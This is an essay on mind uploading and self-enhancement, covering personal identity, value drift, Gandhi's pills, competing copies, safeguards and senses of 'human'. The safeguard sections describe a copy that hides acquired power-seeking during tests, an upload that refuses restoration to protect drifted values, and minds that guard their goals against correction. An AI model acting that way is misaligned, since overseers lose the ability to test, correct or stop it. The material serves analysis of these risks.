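Agar's argument is a good reason to be careful about which abilities to enhance, but it doesn't count equally against all enhancements. Needing less sleep, for example, wouldn't spoil a game of chess. An upload could also keep its old chess ability alongside the new one and choose which to use, though a game might feel different to someone who knew the answers were available.

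### Growing up

Nick Bostrom thinks people could become posthuman, with abilities far beyond any current human's, and still be themselves. His 2008 essay "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" compares this change to growing up. A child becomes an adult with abilities and interests the child couldn't have imagined, and may lose interest in most of its toys, but people don't generally think the child has died. Bostrom suggests that enhancement is more likely to preserve a person if it is gradual and freely chosen, adds abilities without removing old ones, makes sense as part of their life story, and leaves most of their memories, basic desires and relationships in place.

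The comparison with growing up is good evidence that a large change need not be fatal, but weaker evidence that a particular large change is safe. In one of Parfit's examples, a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and is the same insect throughout. In another, an artist repaints a self-portrait until it shows his father. This destroys the self-portrait, although the two pictures are more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly. Whether something survives a change depends on how things of its kind normally continue, and nobody knows what is normal for an enhanced upload. Billions of people have also grown up, and the process ends, whereas enhancing an upload is untried and might continue indefinitely.

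*The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014) argues that a loss of connectedness may matter less when a person is moving towards their ideal self. This seems right for a shy person who has always wanted to be brave. But a person's ideals may also change over the course of a hundred enhancements, and the person who started might have chosen only the first few.

Philosophers who favour a narrative account of identity look at the whole life instead. Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people become persons by understanding their experiences as parts of one continuing story. The story has to fit the facts, so a patient who claims to have lost the battle of Waterloo doesn't become Napoleon. On this kind of view, a great change can belong to one life if the person can explain how it grew out of earlier events. For example, an upload would seem to remain one person if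 it could explain that it gave up music at version 20 to study physics, regretted this, and redesigned its hearing at version 45 so that it could return to music.

David DeGrazia separates this sort of identity from numerical identity. In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), he holds that each of us is a living human organism, so a drug that changes someone's personality doesn't end their existence. It may change their narrative identity, their own sense of who they are, but DeGrazia thinks such a change can be authentic if the person chooses it freely as part of shaping their life. He has discussed a woman who wants to take Prozac to become more outgoing and confident, and sees this as a possible way of creating herself rather than a betrayal of who she really is. An upload is not an organism, so on DeGrazia's view it was never the original person. But it could still have a narrative identity,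 and his defence of chosen change could apply to that.

A life story is imperfect evidence that a person has survived. A very intelligent mind could write a convincing story connecting itself to almost anyone, and much of an enhanced upload's story about the original person would be true because the upload did descend from that person. Someone else might also write the story. Turner and Schneider discuss cameras that record a person's day and arrange the pictures into a narrative, so that the life story becomes "biographical as opposed to autobiographical". An upload with AI components could take this much further, with one component making its decisions and another explaining them as what the upload had always wanted.

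### What people think they could not lose

Psychologists have tested which changes people regard as a threat to identity. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave 148 Americans one of five versions of a story about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In one version his mind is unaffected. In the other four he loses either the ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories of his own life, or his moral conscience. Participants rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

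The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unaffected and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience. Asked to explain their answers, 61% of those who read about the lost conscience said that morality itself gave Jim his identity. Only 34% of those who read about the lost memories said the same of memory.

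A second experiment came closer to deliberate enhancement. The researchers asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that each permanently removed one of 62 traits and nothing else, and to rate how much a person would change, from 0% to 100%. The average rating was 61% for moral traits, 52% for personality traits, 40% for desires and preferences, 39% for memories and 38% for perception. Knowing how to ride a bicycle and remembering time spent commuting to work scored lowest.

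Many of the moral pills would have improved people, including those that removed psychopathy (which scored 74%) and "being a jerk" (64%). Later work by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols (2016), mentioned in *Investigating the Moral Self*, found that moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does. An upload that edited itself to be much kinder might therefore seem more altered than one that gave itself a new sense. Its friends might not mind, because Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that people are more likely to see a change for the better as bringing out someone's true self. A 2025 replication by Lee and Feldman found the same effect at about half the size, 0.20 on a standard measure against 0.39 originally.

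People's willingness to enhance themselves follows a similar pattern. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin published four studies of young, healthy people's attitudes to drugs that would improve their abilities. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt with others, than less fundamental ones such as memory. According to Strohminger and Nichols, kindness and empathy were the traits people least wanted to enhance. But a slogan that presented a drug as helping people to be who they really were could remove the difference, by making them more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait. A company selling upgrades to uploads could presumably use similar slogans.

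The main result about morality seems solid. Feldman and Wong (2025) report replicating it in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, which also compared morality with ideology and religion. However, *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people with more psychopathic traits, though not enough for a diagnosis, put less weight on morality when judging identity, and some put no special weight on it at all.

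These experiments can predict which enhancements would alarm an upload's family, and which ones a cautious upload might want to leave until last, but not which ones it would survive. Even when Jim lost his conscience, his average score was only slightly past the neutral point of 4, so people hardly agreed that he had ceased to exist. The pill experiment measured how different people thought a person would be, and someone can become very different without being replaced. *Identity Is Essentially Moral* (Strohminger, 2018) suggests that people's sense of identity mainly serves to keep track of moral agents, not to tell individuals apart. If so, friends who say that an upload is no longer the same person may mean that they can't trust it any more. That is a good reason for them to worry, but it doesn't show whether the upload will survive the next enhancement.

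## Whether values survive self-modification

A person could survive a long series of enhancements and come out wanting terrible things. A kind doctor who uploads and spends years editing her mind might remember her childhood and every patient, and count as the same person under any theory of personal identity, but no longer care whether patients live or die. The enhancements might instead end her existence but leave a successor who runs her hospital as devotedly as she did. Her values matter more to everyone else than her identity does, because an enhanced upload could be very powerful.

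Travelling, studying or having children can change what people care about, and they are often glad of it. The danger in self-modification is value drift, a change in values that a mind did not intend or would earlier have rejected. This definition also covers some improvements. A slave owner who comes to see slavery as wrong has drifted, because he would earlier have rejected that view.

### Why a mind would protect its goals

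In an example from Yudkowsky, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill some of them if he took it. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, applies the same reasoning to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine would refuse any edit that removed that goal, because the result would be fewer paperclips.

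In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that nearly any sufficiently powerful system with a goal would try to improve itself, since a better algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence. An edit that subtly altered its goal would do damage for just as long, so the system would study itself before changing anything, state its goals clearly and guard them. Otherwise, a system that loves books might accept an arsonist's suggestion and end up burning them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced AI of any design unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

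Omohundro allows a few exceptions. The most realistic, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves threats. A system facing a blackmailer might benefit from rewriting itself to hate giving in, whatever the consequences, and then showing the blackmailer that it had done so. An upload could do the same, but it might still be vindictive long after the blackmailer had gone.

### Why this is harder for an upload

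In the thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he knows what it does. An upload considering an edit to improve its concentration might not know that the edit would also make it less patient with slow people. Arbital distinguishes wanting to keep one's values from being able to keep them. The desire follows from having goals and understanding the consequences of changing them, while the ability takes skill at self-modification.

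No one has found the part of a brain that contains a person's kindness. It presumably depends on connections in many regions, on the levels of several chemicals, and on habits of attention that make someone notice when a friend is upset. If a machine's goals were in a separate piece of readable code, it could leave that code alone and check that no edit affected it. An upload has no such code. (Nor do current AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training.)

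An enhancement could change an upload's values through experience, even if it altered no synapses directly. After a few decades of running much faster than its friends and finding conversation with them slow, an upload might not care much about them.

Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. Fixing that seems harmless, but people's deepest wishes conflict too. A mother may want her son to run his own life but also want to stop him climbing mountains. If she uploaded and made her preferences consistent, she would have to weaken one of these wishes, and afterwards she might regard the change as an obvious correction.

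Omohundro's argument gives a good reason to expect that an upload would try to keep its values, but not that it would succeed. Arbital mentions that a mind without a safe way to modify itself might be too cautious to do so at all. Such an upload would keep its values, but the cycle of self-enhancement would stop.

### A million dollars a pill

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a weaker pill, which reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. With 99% of his old reluctance, Gandhi would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

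The original Gandhi might decide to stop after five pills, because 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of remaining a pacifist. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and doesn't mind dropping to 90%. If every version accepts a successor five points more murderous, after 100 pills Gandhi has earned $100 million and has no reluctance left to kill. The original Gandhi would have been horrified by this result, even though each version was content with its own choice.

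Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary limit that Gandhi commits himself to in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The commitment has to hold after the fifth pill, when he is 95% Gandhi and would rather put the fence at 90%. Alternatively, Gandhi should treat the first pill as a decision to take all 100, since he can predict what each later version of himself will do, and refuse it. Refusing would be wise if he couldn't keep to a limit, but if he could, he would be giving up $5 million unnecessarily.

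An upload could set a similar limit by giving someone else control over its future edits. Unlike Gandhi, though, it wouldn't know how much each edit had changed its values, so it might greatly underestimate the total change.

### Competition between copies

A population's values can change even if no individual's do. Suppose 1% of uploads are willing to let employers edit them for higher output, and their extra earnings pay for enough copies that their numbers grow 10% faster each month than everyone else's. They would be the majority after about four years and 99% of all uploads after eight.

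In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects the winners of such a competition to be groups of copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group, as worker bees do for a hive. Short-lived copies and mass experiments depend on deleting people. Uploads that cared about their own survival would resist deletion, but members of such a group would accept it. Shulman thinks that using only fresh, alert copies for short tasks might multiply output several times over. In a market where wages had fallen to the cost of computing power, uploads that refused deletion might no longer be able to afford to run.

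Willingness to die would also change how these groups fight. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its population to retaliation. If its members were ordinary individuals, each would face a 90% chance of death. Shulman argues that for a superorganism, the losses would be no worse than its everyday deletions, because it could soon replace the lost members.

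Groups of uploaded copies could keep their values very stable by replacing each copy before experience changed its values. The values at risk are those of earlier generations. If an edit raises output but carries some risk of insanity or altered values, competition may force everyone to adopt it anyway. Shulman cites a 2004 warning by Nick Bostrom that unrestrained competition among uploads could eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience.

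Shulman thinks a single global authority could prevent this, and that superorganisms would make one easier to create, because teams of reliable copies could enforce treaties, though they could also enforce a permanent dictatorship. Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, reads the paper as support for the Singularity Institute's view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Shulman recommends choosing the earliest uploads for their benevolence, since later ones may descend from them.

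All this assumes that uploads are cheap and do most of the world's work. If AI does that work for much less, competition will mostly shape AI systems instead. It could still affect uploads that depend on others for computing power, because they would have a reason to become whatever their sponsors liked.

### Decency among equals

Some AI safety writers argue that an upload could keep exactly its original values and still behave badly. In their view, human decency developed among people of roughly equal power, who needed allies and could punish anyone who cheated them. An upload far more capable than everyone else would need no allies and fear no punishment. To prevent abuse, uploads would have to keep their abilities similar, change their ethics or live under strict controls. That makes enhanced uploads a problem much like AI alignment.

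People have often abused unchecked power, as slave owners and prison guards did. But parents have almost complete power over their babies, and most treat them well, so decency doesn't always depend on a balance of power. Parental love might be a poor guide to how an upload would treat billions of strangers, though. Changing the upload's ethics to suit its new position would also be risky, because it would mean editing the values everyone hoped to preserve.

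### Safeguards and what they cost

An upload that enhanced itself in small steps could trace any change in its behaviour to a particular edit, but this would be slow. If each edit had to be tested for a subjective year at five times human speed, testing 100 edits one after another would take 20 years and cost $7 billion. Small steps also wouldn't protect against the problem with Gandhi's pills, since each pill made only a small change.

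Test copies can reveal side effects before the upload accepts an edit. Shulman suggests giving copies psychological tests and putting them in staged situations while observers monitor their software. Large changes should be easy to see, but detecting rare ones takes many trials. If an edit made a copy betray its friends in one situation out of 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 situations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A copy that had come to want power might also suspect a test and behave well until it was over.

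Restoring a saved state undoes an edit completely, but an upload whose values have changed may not agree to be restored. The Gandhi example implies that it will protect its current values, including any it acquired by accident. Somebody else therefore has to hold the saved copy and be able to stop the enhanced version by force. Restoration also erases whatever the upload has learned since the copy was saved. Shulman's superorganisms could restore their members after every shift, but a mind that did this could never enhance itself very far.

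Outside reviewers could approve or reject each edit. The ideal reviewer might be a copy of the upload saved before any enhancement, which friends could wake every few months to question the enhanced version. The copy would know what it cares about, but after enough rounds of edits the enhanced version would be clever enough to persuade it of almost anything. Human reviewers would have the same problem. To do the job properly, they would also need to read the upload's private thoughts and veto changes to its mind, and most people wouldn't willingly give anyone that much power.

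A friendly AI could be a much better adviser, because it might understand the brain well enough to predict how an edit would affect sympathy or patience. It would also be harder to fool. But the upload's values would be only as safe as the AI's. Even if the AI meant well, an upload that always took its advice might gradually become the AI's idea of a good person rather than the upload's own.

### The people in the test copies

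If uploads are conscious, a test copy is a person who may suffer. Shulman expects that most experiments imitating drugs, surgery or genetic changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and he considers the ability to delete failures essential to the research. In "Ethics of Brain Emulations" (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposed assuming as a precaution that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain, and treating it accordingly. Under that rule, deleting a failed copy of a human being could amount to killing a person.

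Researchers could reduce the harm by blocking a copy's pain and stopping a test at the first sign of distress. They could also pause failed copies instead of deleting them, in the hope of repairing them later. Storing a thousand paused copies would take at most about 100,000 large hard drives.

Consent is more difficult because the original might agree to the tests, but the copies have to live through them and may change their minds. If Cerullo is right that people can branch, a volunteer with 999 test copies continues as 1,000 people, 999 of whom wake up in the laboratory, so the volunteer shouldn't assume that the tests will happen to somebody else. Members of a superorganism might sincerely consent to deletion, but Shulman notes that their makers could use psychological methods to strengthen that willingness, which makes the consent less reassuring. Staged situations also work only if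 the copies don't know they are staged, so testers would have to deceive them systematically.

Theft is another danger. In "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" (2013), Peter Eckersley and Sandberg argued that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether anyone can keep computers secure.

These protections make it harder to find out what an edit does. Stopping tests early, for instance, would hide the slow changes in character that long tests are meant to reveal. An upload that refused to experiment on copies would have to experiment on itself, and if it was powerful, everyone else would share the risk.

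### What people would want if they were wiser

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a way to benefit from better judgement without first changing anyone. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. For example, if you ask for box A because you want a diamond that is actually in box B, Yudkowsky would say that your volition is to have box B. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

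The idea can also serve as a theory of what is right. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents it as a way to make sense of the common belief that people can be mistaken about right and wrong and can learn to do better. This gives a test for telling moral growth from value drift. The former slave owner has improved if his earlier self would have agreed with him after learning more and thinking longer. Gandhi's pills fail the test because they change what he wants without teaching him anything.

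The alternative is to make people wiser and then ask them what matters. They would use their best current guess to decide how to enhance themselves, the enhanced people would make the next guess, and so on. An early mistake would affect the minds of the people who later had to notice it. With Yudkowsky's method, the original people remain as they were and can object to the answer.

But nobody knows how to build an AI that could do the calculation, and the AI would already have to be trustworthy enough to report the result honestly. The answer might depend on arbitrary choices, such as which facts the imagined people learn first. If the AI models them growing wiser in stages and lets each stage choose the next, the calculation could repeat the story of Gandhi's pills. And if its models of people were detailed enough to be conscious, they would raise the same moral problem as test copies.

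One advantage of enhanced people is that others can argue with them. In an older debate about the two approaches, supporters of enhancement argued that it might be ready sooner, since a theory of how to capture human preferences could take too long to develop. That argument is weaker if advanced AI arrives before any upload. Interviewing ordinary people and studying what they have written is an easier way to learn about human values and doesn't require slicing anyone's brain, but it won't reveal what they would think after a thousand years of reflection.

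### Enhancing someone trustworthy

Some people see enhanced uploads as a route to safe superintelligence. They would upload a person with good values and raise that person's abilities step by step. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue, discusses a more modest version in which uploaded AI safety researchers simply run faster. Both plans rely on the upload keeping its human values.

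The most detailed objections date from 2026. The effects of making a person far more intelligent would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose architecture engineers control. Developers can already inspect language models closely, and will have spent far more effort designing and testing AI than testing uploads by the time uploads exist.

The upload might not have the person's values even before it modifies itself. If engineers fill gaps in the scan with trained networks, the result could behave just like the person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as it learned in ways no human does. Its values would then be human only to the extent that they came from the parts engineers had copied.

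Supporters can reply that people have judged one another for thousands of years but have only a few years of experience with capable AI. A candidate for uploading might have behaved honestly for decades, including at times when lying would have benefited them. Observers could also record every neuron of an upload, though they would need better tools to understand the recordings. The reply is strongest for a group of slightly enhanced uploads who watch one another and stop well short of superintelligence. A candidate's record as a human becomes less relevant with each further enhancement.

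Timing may be the bigger obstacle. The plan requires everyone else to stop improving AI that is cheaper and already more capable, which probably means a global pause. Spending $100 million on emulation now might bring uploads forward by 0.3 months once such AI exists. That helps only if the pause would have collapsed during exactly that time. Let h be the chance each month that the pause collapses, T the number of months needed to build an upload, and Δ the number of months saved. Then

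chance that the time saved matters ≈ hΔe^(−hT)

This is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the maximum is only 0.9%, and 0.3% is more realistic because the pause is unlikely to be that well timed. The same estimate gives a 10% chance that uploads would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that countries could then agree on a pause. If uploads that arrived in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, the $100 million would reduce that risk by about three in a million.

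The two 10% figures are guesses, but raising both to 50% would still leave the reduction below one in ten thousand. The calculation counts only the benefit of getting uploads slightly earlier, so it is an argument against funding emulation research now, not against using uploads if a long pause made them available. But a pause long enough to build and test enhanced uploads would also give ordinary safety researchers years to work, at far lower cost.

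## What "still human" could mean for an enhanced upload

An enhanced upload might be the same person as before, and care about the same things, without being human. Whether it counts as human depends on what the word means, and people use it in at least five senses. The differences would matter for an upload, though they rarely matter today because everyone with a human mind also has human parents and a human body.

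Suppose a woman called Nora uploads at 60. At first she is a faithful copy with a virtual body, and we assume for the sake of argument that she is conscious and still Nora. Ten years later she has ten times as much memory and runs five times as fast. Much later, after a hundred edits, AI components do most of her planning and remembering, and she has permanently joined her mind to those of several other uploads. We can call the result the composite.

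### Five tests

In biology, being human means belonging to a species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no physical, genetic or behavioural feature is now considered essential for belonging to a species, whereas an atom must have 79 protons to be gold. The philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a lineage, held together by descent. He thought that animals exactly like an extinct pterodactyl would be a new species if they evolved from different ancestors. In the biological sense, then, a human is an organism descended from human beings by reproduction.

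Nora fails the species test once she becomes software. If surgeons had instead replaced her neurons with chips and left the rest of her body alive, she would arguably still pass, even if the chips made her cleverer than any upload. A patient in a permanent coma also passes, so we can learn very little about a mind from this test.

Another sense of "human" is having human nature. Hull was sceptical. He argued that even if all humans share some trait, that is a temporary fact about a changing species, and someone born without the trait would be no less human. The idea survives his criticism if human nature is defined more loosely, as a cluster of typical traits that nobody needs to have in full. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* lists some traits found in cultures all over the world, including cooking, envy, gossip, jokes, mourning and music.

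Just after the scan, Nora has nearly all the psychological traits in the cluster, though she now cooks only for pleasure. The social traits become harder to keep up once she runs at five times human speed. If her grandson is born on the day she speeds up, she will have lived another 90 years by the time he is 18. The composite may still enjoy music, but it is hard to say what marriage or gossip would mean to it. The test can give only a rough answer because a cluster describes a population better than an individual, and a person who lacks one of its traits, such as a man who never laughs at a joke, is unusual but still fully human.

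Having a human kind of mind is a slightly different test from the cluster, which is mostly about what people do. A mind passes this test if it works in roughly the way human minds do, within similar limits. Uploading and enhancement undermine those limits in different ways.

A mind could also be human by inheritance, if it got its language, knowledge and values from people and carries them on. Moravec called his book *Mind Children* because he thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture instead of its genes. Nora passes this test at every stage, and the composite might know more about Shakespeare than anyone alive. But an AI model trained on human writing also passes, at least on language and knowledge.

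Finally, someone can be human in the sense that courts and neighbours treat them as human. In the United States, a person is legally dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. Under that rule, a destructive scan would leave Nora legally dead, even if her upload could talk to people afterwards. Her daughter might still treat the upload as human from their first conversation. This status can differ between countries and change overnight without any change in the upload, and it doesn't settle what rights the upload ought to have.

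| Sense of "human" | Just uploaded | More memory and speed | Composite | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the species | no | no | no | uploading |
| Typical human traits | nearly all the psychological ones | most | few | enhancement |
| Human kind of mind | mostly | doubtful | no | both |
| Heir of human culture | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Treated as human | by family, perhaps not by law | by people who know her | unlikely | both |

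People who say an upload obviously isn't human are probably thinking of the species, while those who say it obviously is may be thinking of its mind or its family. Both can be right about Nora on the day after her scan. It is harder to call the composite human, because the only test it clearly passes is one that some artificial minds also pass.

### The limits of a human mind

Sotala argues that human beings occupy a narrow region in a vast space of possible minds, held there by various constraints, several of which technology could remove. People might connect their brains until nobody could say where one mind stopped, rewrite their own desires, or hand over more and more of their thinking to outside software. Sotala quotes a scenario from Nick Bostrom in which people pay outside services for arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. In Sotala's version, they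 remove the parts of their brains they no longer use, until no conscious experience is left.

Sotala describes a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman to show what can happen when constraints disappear. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything except reproduce, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala expects minds to similarly lose whatever no longer helps them compete, and doubts that anyone will prevent it.

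This alarming comparison, like other arguments from competition, doesn't apply to an upload that can live on its savings. Sotala also points out, more usefully for Nora, that many human traits depend on limits, so removing a limit can unintentionally remove a trait.

The body is the hardest limit to assess, because neuroscientists don't know how much of it a mind needs. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation would have to include the whole body or only the brain, but they expect it to need signals from hormones and neuropeptides as well as sight and sound.

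People with locked-in syndrome, often caused by a stroke in the brainstem, can move little more than their eyes, yet most can still think and remember. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues analysed answers from 65 patients, 47 of whom described themselves as happy. The patients who answered may have been doing better than those who didn't, but they show that a recognisably human mental life can continue with almost no movement.

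Experiments on facial expressions suggest that the body has a modest influence on feelings. In 2022 the Many Smiles Collaboration published a test with 3,878 people from 19 countries. Copying a smile from a photograph made people feel somewhat happier, but holding a pen between the teeth, the method that had made the idea famous, gave no clear result.

Neither kind of evidence covers a mind with no body. Locked-in patients still have heartbeats, hormones and hunger, and they learned to think in bodies that moved. If Seth is right that emotions come from the brain's predictions about the state of the body, Nora's virtual body would have to do more than look convincing. It would need a heart that races when she is frightened and a stomach that feels empty before lunch. If engineers left these out to save money, she might lose part of her emotional life before she enhanced anything. The composite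 could have no body or a dozen, and nobody has evidence about what either would be like.

Nora's mortality changes as soon as she uploads. She could still die if someone deleted every copy of her or if nobody paid for the chips, but she wouldn't age, and unlike a biological human, she could be restored from a backup after most accidents.

Uploading doesn't affect her single stream of thought, provided nobody copies her. The composite either no longer has a single stream or has one where there used to be several. But even a single stream isn't strictly necessary for being human. Nobody thinks that patients stop being human when surgeons disconnect the two halves of their brain, even if they then have two streams of thought.

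Memory limits affect more of human life than people tend to notice. Most adults can hold only about four items in mind at once, which is one reason they break up phone numbers, draw diagrams and lose track of characters in long novels. If Nora's enhancement covers this kind of memory, she can hold about forty items, and conversation designed for people who can hold four might seem very simple to her. Forgetting also eases grief and helps old quarrels fade, so someone with perfect recall would have to forgive people without its help.

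People can't directly rewrite their desires. They can go to therapy, meditate or avoid the pub, but the results are slow and partial. Once Nora is software, her desires could in principle be edited, even if she never edits them and nobody yet knows which connections to change. Sotala imagines someone who turns up their mood slightly after a bad day, finds the thought of permanent bliss less off-putting as a result, and turns their mood up again.

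This limit may be the most important because it protects the others. A person who misses having a body has a reason to get one back, unless they can delete the longing. If Nora gave her daughter the only key to those settings, she would have chosen the limit herself, and her daughter might one day return the key.

Uploading by itself makes Nora less mortal and her desires less fixed, while extra memory and joined minds come from enhancement. Whether uploading also changes her body depends on the engineers.

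### In defence of human nature

Some critics think that people who leave human nature behind lose something valuable. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama defends this view in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than the environment. He thinks political equality rests on an essential quality that all human beings share, which he calls Factor X. He identifies it with the way reason, language, emotion and consciousness combine in a whole human being, rather than with any one of them. He worries that if some people altered that whole, nobody could say what rights the altered and unaltered should have in relation to each other.

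Fukuyama also argues that good and bad traits are linked, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. This is a sensible warning to anyone who can edit their own brain. His definition depends on genes, but an upload's traits also came from genes, through the scanned brain, so just after the scan Nora seems to have every psychological ingredient of Factor X. His argument about equality mainly gives other people a reason to worry about the composite, and doesn't show that becoming part of it would be bad for Nora.

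The bioethicist Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, is more concerned with what happens to the person who changes. In a 2001 essay on immortality, he argued that people take life seriously because their time is limited. He also argued that beings who couldn't die would have nothing to risk, so they couldn't be brave as a soldier or firefighter can. He asked whether tennis professionals would really get more from life if they could play 25% more games.

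Backups would take away only some of this seriousness. Nora can still lose her daughter, break a promise or waste a decade, and a backup doesn't undo any of that for anyone else. Kass's case is stronger against an upload that restores itself whenever something goes wrong than against one that merely lives a long time.

Kass separately objected in 2003 that someone who becomes calmer through years of practice understands and takes part in the change, whereas a drug produces calm without their effort or understanding. This difference remains even if they choose to take the drug, and an edit to Nora's synapses would resemble the drug. The objection shows that an edited virtue may be less of an achievement, but not that it is worthless, since a person born patient didn't achieve their patience either.

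Agar's objection concerns the enhanced person's own good. *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) adds to his earlier case against radical enhancement by distinguishing the results an ability produces from the value of using it. Someone who takes a helicopter to the top of a mountain gets there without the experience of climbing it. Agar thinks people can identify with efforts on a human scale, and that an enhancement that is greater by any objective measure can still be worth less to the person who has it.

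Of these arguments, Agar's is the most relevant to someone who chose to change, because it is about what Nora herself could lose. How much that loss should count depends on why she values mathematics. If she mainly wants the theorems, the extra memory is well worth having, but it may take away the struggle, which could be the part she values. After the edit she might not miss the struggle, and it is unclear whether that would make the loss smaller or just harder to notice.

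### Reasons to become posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity far greater than any current human could reach without new technology. He considers three general capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes memory and the appreciation of music or humour), and enjoying life and responding well to other people.

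On this definition, Nora may be posthuman as soon as she wakes up, before any enhancement, because an upload on well-maintained hardware could stay healthy for many centuries. The definition also allows someone to be both posthuman and human. A flesh-and-blood woman who was still fit at 400 would have a posthuman capacity and remain a member of the human species.

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people alive today. He starts from what people already want. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said it would be worth watching their diet, exercising, and avoiding alcohol and stress if that would let them live that long. Bostrom takes this as a sign that people's general remarks about long life are a poor guide to what they would choose.

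For thinking, he relies on the judgement of people who are already highly able. He suggests that gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. If gaining more ability is worthwhile all the way up the human range, it would be odd if further gains stopped being worthwhile exactly where that range ends. He admits that the evidence is anecdotal and that the argument isn't a proof.

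Agar would deny the last step, and neither of them has evidence from outside the human range. Enhanced uploads could eventually provide some through their testimony, but the operation that enhanced an upload could also have changed what it values. If the composite says that it is delighted with its existence, someone may have edited it to feel that way. A musician, by contrast, doesn't acquire a skill and the belief that it is worth having in a single operation. Testimony from an upload that had enlarged its memory without changing its desires would be stronger evidence.

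Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep valley. A sage climbs the mountain, sees plains, forests and the sea, and points out that so much land probably contains something valuable. That is a good reason to explore. But unlike an explorer, who can walk home if he dislikes the plains, an upload that changes what it likes may never want to go back.

Bostrom's answers to some of the critics are brief but effective. Some worry that human culture would bore posthumans, and he replies that someone who learns to love Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. He points out that posthumans could still be vulnerable and dependent. He thinks a trait's being natural doesn't count in its favour, because human nature contains too much that is bad. His *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* addresses the fear, common among opponents of enhancement such as Kass and Fukuyama, that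 posthumans would be debased, and argues that they could have dignity too.

Bostrom limits his claims by setting aside cost, risk and the effects on society, and by assuming that posthumans would have a society that suits them as well as ours suits us. An early upload would have no such society. If Nora were the only person running at five times human speed, she could have great abilities but nobody to talk to at her own pace.

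Bostrom also accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for particular people. His example is Mr Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and she deeply wishes that he not become posthuman. Bloggs might gain a great deal from enhancement and still be worse off overall. Bostrom is probably too quick to treat this as a special case, since many people love someone who would have a strong opinion about their becoming posthuman.

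### Loyalty to humanity

None of this yet explains why being human as such should matter, apart from the good things that usually come with it. Bernard Williams thought that it does matter, to human beings. In *The Human Prejudice*, he points out that if people hear there are human beings in a burning building, they mobilise every resource they can to save them. The fact that the victims are human is reason enough, and people don't first ask how rational or self-aware they are.

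Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call preferring human beings "speciesism" and compare it to racism. Bernard Williams replies that no creature is more important than another except from somebody's point of view, so the preference can't be a mistake about how important human beings are. He says the same is true of the qualities some critics would rather protect, such as rationality or self-awareness. He concludes that concern for human beings is a form of loyalty, like loyalty to a people or a culture.

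Williams tests this by imagining aliens who are good-looking, kind and reasonable, and better than people at running peaceful societies. The aliens propose to painlessly remove human prejudices and any cultural peculiarities that get in the way. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would feel bound on principle to join them. He thinks people who resisted under the slogan "Defend humanity" would be making an ethical appeal that everyone already understands.

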